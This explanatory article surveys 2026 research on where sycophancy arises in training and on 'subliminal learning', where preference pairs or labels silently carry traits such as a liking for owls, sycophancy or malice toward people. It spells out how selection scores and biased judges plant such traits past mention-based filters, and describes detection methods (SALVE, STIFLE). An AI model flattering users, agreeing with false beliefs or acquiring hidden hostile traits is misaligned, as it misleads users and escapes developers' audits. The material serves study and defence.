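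Other evidence suggests that much sycophancy comes from earlier in training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, every model already scored at least 92% as high as it would after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one case, the largest increase came after preference training, when reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers raised OLMo 3's tendency to echo users' opinions from 81.8% to 93.5%.

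These models trained on preference pairs, so the results don't show what a reward based on thumbs ratings would do. The results are also compatible with OpenAI's explanation, because a model can learn to flatter during fine-tuning and then flatter more when a later reward encourages it.

The choice of test may explain some of the disagreement. Many tests count how often a model changes its answer after a user objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), which covers 13 models at different stages, points out that this count also depends on the model's initial confidence in its answer. Suppose an objection lowers the confidence of two models by 20 percentage points each. The one that was 90% sure will keep its answer, while the one that was 60% sure may change it. Later training changes initial confidence far more than it changes the effect of the objection.

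Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found evidence for OpenAI's suspicion about memory. Across 14 models, placing a user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. Changing the thumbs reward would not remove that effect, because it arises while the model is in use.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from making the model more sycophantic than it was before. To apply it, a developer needs a way to tell which of the user's beliefs are false.

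## Traits carried by preference data that never mentions them

Developers can find flattery by looking for it in a model's responses, but preference data can also teach a model traits that none of the prompts or responses in the data mention. In experiments from 2026, researchers chose ordinary-looking preference pairs, or the labels on them, to produce such traits. Models trained on this data began to bring up owls, agree with users' mistakes or express hostility to people. Nobody yet knows how often human labels produce such traits by accident.

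### Number sequences that changed a favourite animal

This research grew out of an experiment without any preference labels. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a system prompt saying that it loved owls. They asked this model, the teacher, to continue lists of numbers, and kept only outputs that consisted entirely of numbers in the right format. They then trained another copy of the original model, the student, to imitate the lists. The student had no system prompt about owls and its training data contained no mention of animals, yet it named the owl as its favourite animal much more often than before. They use the term subliminal learning for cases where a model acquires a trait from another model's output even though the output has no meaningful connection with the trait.

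The experiment also worked when the teacher favored other animals or trees, and when it produced computer code or written-out reasoning instead of numbers. A teacher that gave harmful answers passed on that tendency too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The evidence suggests that the filter didn't miss a hint about owls. Language models couldn't reliably detect the trait in the data, and the researchers found no sign of it when they read many examples themselves. The strongest evidence is that numbers from GPT-4.1 nano changed students built on the same model, but not students built on Qwen2.5, which should also have been able to learn from a readable hint. Cloud and colleagues also proved that when teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student's weights towards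 the teacher's.

Traits can also pass between different models, though more weakly. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained a Llama model on a million number lists written by a Qwen model whose system prompt was about loving cats. The Llama model then named the cat in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000. A Qwen model trained on the same lists did so in 57% to 80%.

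### How thousands of weak signals add up

In those experiments the teacher wrote the training text. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) showed that existing preference pairs can also carry hidden traits, and proposed an explanation for both cases.

Imagine a table with a row for every possible system prompt and a column for every possible combination of prompt and response. Each cell holds the log-probability that a model gives to that response under that system prompt. The full table would be far too large to compute, but earlier measurements on parts of it found a simple structure. A list of roughly 10,000 numbers for each row and another for each column is enough to approximate the cells:

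log p(y | x, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(x, y)

Here s is the system prompt, φ(s) is the list for its row, and ψ(x, y) is the list for the column with prompt x and response y. A table with this property is approximately low-rank.

Adding a system prompt about owls shifts the model from its default row to another row in a direction v, making responses whose ψ points along v more likely. Training can produce a similar shift without a system prompt. In their lecture notes on this work, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Syla and Li (2026) explain that training is assumed to move mainly the default row, in a direction set by the sum of the training examples. If that sum points partly along v, the trained model will behave somewhat as if it had the system prompt.

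Most text has nothing to do with owls, but its ψ still points very slightly towards or away from the owl direction v. As a rough illustration, suppose each example contributes 0.1 along v, and +1 or −1 at random along every other direction. Over 10,000 examples, the contributions along v add up to 1,000, while the random contributions along any other direction mostly cancel and typically leave about 100.

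In an ordinary dataset the small contributions along v would also have mixed signs and would largely cancel. Aden-Ali and colleagues prevent this by keeping only the pairs that point the right way. They call the method logit-linear selection, and it scores each pair by

w = [ log p(y₊ | x, s) − log p(y₋ | x, s) ] − [ log p(y₊ | x) − log p(y₋ | x) ]

The first bracket is the chosen response's lead over the rejected one with the system prompt, and the second is its lead without the prompt. The table applies the formula to two invented pairs, one about stains and one about household budgets, using a system prompt about loving owls.

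| | Pair about stains | Pair about budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities without the system prompt (chosen, rejected) | −40.0, −38.0 | −30.0, −35.0 |
| Chosen response's lead | −2.0 | +5.0 |
| Log-probabilities with the system prompt (chosen, rejected) | −41.0, −39.6 | −31.5, −36.0 |
| Chosen response's lead | −1.4 | +4.5 |
| Score w | +0.6 | −0.5 |

The method keeps the pair about stains and drops the one about budgets, though neither mentions owls. The system prompt made all four responses less likely, and the score depends only on which response's likelihood fell less in each pair. A reader comparing the two pairs would have no reason to connect either with an animal.

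The full method also divides each score by the length of the responses, then keeps the highest-scoring pairs and trains a model on them with DPO. Under simplifying assumptions, Aden-Ali and colleagues proved that this training shifts the model's preferences between responses in a direction correlated with the system prompt's effect. They expect selection to work less well on supervised fine-tuning data, because such datasets tend to be less varied and their examples already point towards some other behaviour. In preference data, the differences between chosen and rejected responses cover more directions, which leaves more to select from.

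### Selecting traits from existing labels

The main experiments used Tulu 2.5, a large collection of public preference data. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) describes how the team scored the pairs with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, kept the top tenth and removed examples directly related to the trait. For animals, they removed every example that mentioned the target animal. A model trained on the pairs selected for elephants answered a question about personal finance by warning of "the elephant in the bushes", a large bill that could trample the whole plan. In another test, the system prompt told the model to speak only a single language, such as Spanish. The researchers kept only English examples, and the trained model still answered in Spanish. In a third test, they used a prompt about an evil ruler to select pairs that led to hostile answers.

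Feng and colleagues applied the method to four datasets labeled by people, including SHP, whose labels come from Reddit votes. They used a system prompt about loving owls, and a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model as both the model that scored the pairs and the model being trained.

| Dataset | Pairs scored | Share with a positive owl score | Pairs used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 1,550,000 | 48.0% | 37,209 |
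| SHP | 327,976 | 47.0% | 15,000 |
| HH-RLHF | 112,878 | 47.0% | 14,995 |
| OpenAssistant | 32,939 | 42.4% | 13,978 |

The researchers left every human label as it was and chose only which pairs to keep. They removed the Stack Exchange examples that mentioned owls, and at most seven prompts in the other datasets mentioned them. They also cut each response to its first 20 tokens. They asked the trained models for short stories and counted how many contained an owl. Owls appeared in 0.5% of the original model's stories. Training on selected pairs from SHP or Stack Exchange could raise that share, though how much depended heavily on the training settings.

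Unlike number lists, preference pairs selected for a trait readily affect unrelated models. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used the small OLMo 2 model to select 25,000 of 740,000 Tulu 2.5 pairs for sycophancy, and another 25,000 for malice towards people. They trained that model and four others, including Llama and Qwen models, on each set. Both traits were stronger than after training on random pairs, and the effect appeared even in models seven or eight times the size of the one used for selection.

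To measure sycophancy, Hu and colleagues asked the model factual questions in which the user suggested an answer but said they were unsure. They compared the model's accuracy after correct and wrong suggestions. A larger gap means the model follows the user more. The model had learned the trait from a selection of ordinary preference pairs and showed it on these factual questions.

Aden-Ali and colleagues argue that the transfer occurs because different models have similar ψ lists, so a pair that points slightly towards sycophancy in one model will often do so in another. This fits the results but doesn't explain why number lists transfer so much less. Perhaps models are more alike in how they handle ordinary language than in how they handle arbitrary numbers.

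Selection doesn't work on every dataset. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) also tested the method on data made by delta learning, in which a stronger model writes the chosen responses and a weaker one writes the rejected responses. Across 24 trained models with various settings, selection added less than 3% to sycophancy compared with random pairs. The researchers reproduced the original effect when they switched to Tulu 2.5. Selection may fail on delta-learning data partly because the pairs all contrast the same two sources and so offer fewer directions to select from.

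### A bias carried by the choice between neutral responses

Swapping the labels on the pair about budgets would change its score from −0.5 to +0.5. Someone who controls the labels could therefore push a model towards a trait without writing any of the text. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, one as the student and the other as the judge.

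The unbiased student wrote five continuations for each list of numbers. The judge calculated how likely each continuation was under a system prompt about loving cats and under a neutral one. The continuation whose likelihood rose most under the cat prompt, compared with the neutral one, became the chosen response, and the one whose likelihood rose least became the rejected response. The researchers trained one copy of the student on these pairs and another on the same pairs with every label swapped. They trained a control copy on pairs picked without any bias.

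To test the result, they asked each copy, in many wordings, to choose its favourite of five animals, and recorded the probability it gave each option. The table shows the change in preference for the target animal, in points.

| Target animal | DPO, normal labels against control | DPO, swapped labels against control | Gap between normal and swapped, DPO | Gap between normal and swapped, supervised fine-tuning |
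|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 | 1.22 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 | 2.26 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 | 1.35 |

The labels moved the student strongly in both directions for cats and lions. The two copies trained on identical text, so only the direction of the labels can explain the gap between them. The effect was slight for pandas. Magistrali and colleagues suspect the signal was weaker because the judge initially had less of a preference for pandas, but they haven't confirmed this.

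Supervised fine-tuning had a much smaller effect on cats and lions, probably because it uses only one response from each pair. The student had written that response, so most of the training repeated what it already did. In DPO, what the two responses share mostly cancels, so the judge's bias makes up more of the signal. But DPO used up to 30,000 examples and supervised fine-tuning only up to 10,000, so part of the difference may come from the amount of data.

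In a second round, the trained students wrote new lists for the judge. The gap grew for all three animals with supervised fine-tuning (from 1.22 to 1.92 for cats) and shrank for all three with DPO (from 13.34 to 8.24 for cats).

The judge's labels could carry more than the single bit per comparison that Magistrali and colleagues describe. The judge picked the best and worst of five responses, which has 20 possible outcomes, or about 4.3 bits, and it could search for the two that differed most in the biased direction. A true one-bit test would give the judge two responses and ask only which is better.

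The results were far less consistent in a version of this test where the judge read two continuations and named the one that better reflected its "inner preferences". When the judge's bias came only from its system prompt, the student trained on normal labels favoured cats more than the student trained on swapped labels in 0% of the questions, so the labels had shifted the preference in the wrong direction. Using a judge already trained to prefer the target animal worked better for lions (84%) and pandas (62%), but still failed for cats (2%).

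The strong results therefore depend on the dataset builder having access to the judge's log-probabilities, and on the student being a copy of the judge. They all come from experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model and lists of numbers. The study did not test the way AI judges are usually used, which is to compare the quality of two meaningful responses and return a verdict in text.

### What filtering misses

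A common safeguard is to delete training examples that mention an unwanted trait. Researchers had already done this in these experiments. The pairs selected for elephants never mentioned elephants, and the pairs that taught Spanish were entirely in English, so stricter filtering for mentions would have removed nothing more.

Asking a language model to review the pairs one at a time has a similar weakness. Each pair contributes so little that it may look harmless even to a careful reader, and the trait appears only when the pairs are combined. An audit like Movva and colleagues' covers whole datasets, but it reports differences that someone can describe, such as tone or formatting, which excludes a slight lean towards owls.

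Reducing feedback to a single choice removes the rater's words, but many choices together can still follow a pattern unrelated to quality. Logit-linear selection shows this more clearly than the biased judge does, because the selector only decides whether to keep or drop each pair. That decision carries at most one bit, and the selector produces neither the labels nor the responses.

A more sensitive filter can still help, because some supposedly hidden traits may leave faint clues in the data. Feng and colleagues examined a related dataset of answers to everyday questions, written by a model with a hidden preference for Catholicism. An earlier filter had removed answers that referred to Catholicism, but about one in 200 still contained words such as "grace" or "reverence". They regenerated the data and filtered it with a different language model, which was much more likely to reject such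 words. In one setting, a model trained on the result named Catholicism about half as often.

A developer who already suspects a trait could also use the selection score to check for it, by writing a system prompt for the trait, scoring every pair and seeing whether the average is unusually high. This check follows from the formula, but it requires the developer to guess the right trait.

### Recovering a hidden trait as text

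SALVE, a method from Hu and colleagues, searches for the system prompt that would make an unchanged model agree best with the labels, which avoids guessing the trait in advance. If someone selected the pairs with a prompt about sycophancy, a similar prompt should come close to the best fit.

SALVE first replaces the system prompt with a "soft prompt", a series of 256 vectors that needn't correspond to any words, and adjusts these vectors to minimise the DPO loss while keeping the model's weights fixed. SALVE then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the vectors into sentences. The result is often generic, so SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time, tests each candidate as a real system prompt on 256 training examples, and keeps the candidates that fit those examples best.

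One prompt recovered for the sycophancy data ended with "agree with every single thing I say". Others were odder, including one in which the writer promised only compliments and then warned of being "very judgmental about carbs".

To score the recovered prompts, Hu and colleagues had a language model read each one and predict five ways training might change a model. A second model checked whether any of the predictions matched the real trait. The researchers repeated this ten times per prompt. They ran SALVE three times on each of the five models. For sycophancy, nine of the 15 prompts led to a correct prediction at least 80% of the time, including at least one prompt from every model. Another five did so at most 10% of the time. The method also found malice with almost all the models, and random pairs almost always produced generic prompts with scores near zero.

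A developer can run this search before training on a dataset, but one run isn't enough, and finding nothing doesn't prove that the data is clean. A single prompt can describe only the strongest effects. Each dataset in these tests also had one planted trait, and several weak traits might be much harder to recover.

The search also found traits that training had failed to transfer. Hu and colleagues trained Llama students on number lists from teachers with a favourite animal. The students hardly changed, yet SALVE usually recovered a prompt that named the animal. When they changed the training slightly, for example by adding 16 random tokens to the system prompt, the students did pick up the preference. A dataset that seems harmless in one training run may therefore have a strong effect in another.

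Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, look for the trait in the weights instead. Their method, STIFLE, trains a separate copy of the student on each of several datasets, all written by the same teacher but for different tasks. A trait present in everything the teacher writes should change the weights in much the same way in every copy, while skills such as coding should change them by different amounts. STIFLE averages the weight changes and reduces the influence of directions that vary a lot between copies. The remaining direction is an estimate of the trait, which a developer can exaggerate to see what it does and then remove.

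On animal preferences, STIFLE recovered the traits without being told what they were and suppressed them with almost no loss of task ability. But it returns a direction even when there is no trait, so someone still has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues tested it on text that a teacher had written. Applying it to preference labels would presumably require several datasets labelled by the same judge.

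### Why restraining training can strengthen the effect

Developers often use regularization, a general name for techniques that limit how freely training can change a model. In most of their tests, Feng and colleagues found that regularization let unrelated traits in, rather than keeping them out as one might expect.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a model's original weights and trains small additions to them. Its rank sets how many independent directions each addition can use. After training on about 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a system prompt about loving cats, a model trained on all its weights named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. A model trained using LoRA with a rank of 1, the tightest restriction, did so 87% of the time. Penalising large weight changes and adding more distinct examples also strengthened the transfer of the teacher's preference.

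The proposed explanation is that a hidden preference is a simple change that helps a little with every example. A restricted model can't memorise the lists one by one, as a model with more freedom can, so it relies more on what all the lists have in common, which here includes the preference for cats.

With preference pairs, the relevant setting is β, which controls how closely DPO keeps the policy to the reference model. Feng and colleagues trained on the pairs selected for owls from SHP and Stack Exchange. With β at 0.02 or below, the models either barely acquired the trait or lost coherence. Raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the trait, but at 0.64 some or all of that gain disappeared. LoRA again transferred the trait more strongly than full fine-tuning wherever the trait transferred at all, but the differences between LoRA ranks were smaller and less consistent than with number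 lists.

Raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 also made the model better at predicting the labels of pairs it hadn't yet trained on. A developer who chose β by that measure would have strengthened the hidden trait without noticing. These results lean towards the worst case because, for each setting, the researchers reported the learning rate that produced the strongest trait among those that kept the model's stories coherent.

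### Whether ordinary human labels do this

In every clear case so far of a trait hidden in human-labelled pairs, researchers had deliberately selected the pairs. Hu and colleagues kept only about 3% of the available pairs, and random samples of the same size did not have the same effect. In Feng and colleagues' four datasets, slightly fewer than half of the pairs had a positive owl score before selection, so there is no sign that the labellers had accidentally favoured owls. This count covers one trait and one small model, and it ignores the size of each score.

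The theory allows for accidental cases, because it requires only that the labels lean consistently in some direction, whatever the cause. Thousands of raters who share a habit could produce such a lean, and so could a routine filter that removes some kinds of pairs more often than others. But people can't calculate a model's log-probabilities, so they can't pick the most effective pairs as the selection method does.

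*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* provides the closest evidence. It reports that when models were trained with DPO on randomly sampled delta-learning pairs, sycophancy increased with the number of pairs, although nobody had selected them for that trait. Hu and colleagues cite this as early evidence of hidden transfer outside purpose-built datasets. But different models wrote the chosen and rejected responses in each pair, so the trait may come from the models rather than from anyone's judgment.

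AI labels are a more immediate concern than human ones, since the judge and the student may be versions of the same model. A developer could test for accidental transfer by training one model on a dataset's real labels and another on the same pairs with random labels, then comparing their behaviour on matters the data never mentions. None of these studies reports such a comparison for ordinary human labels.
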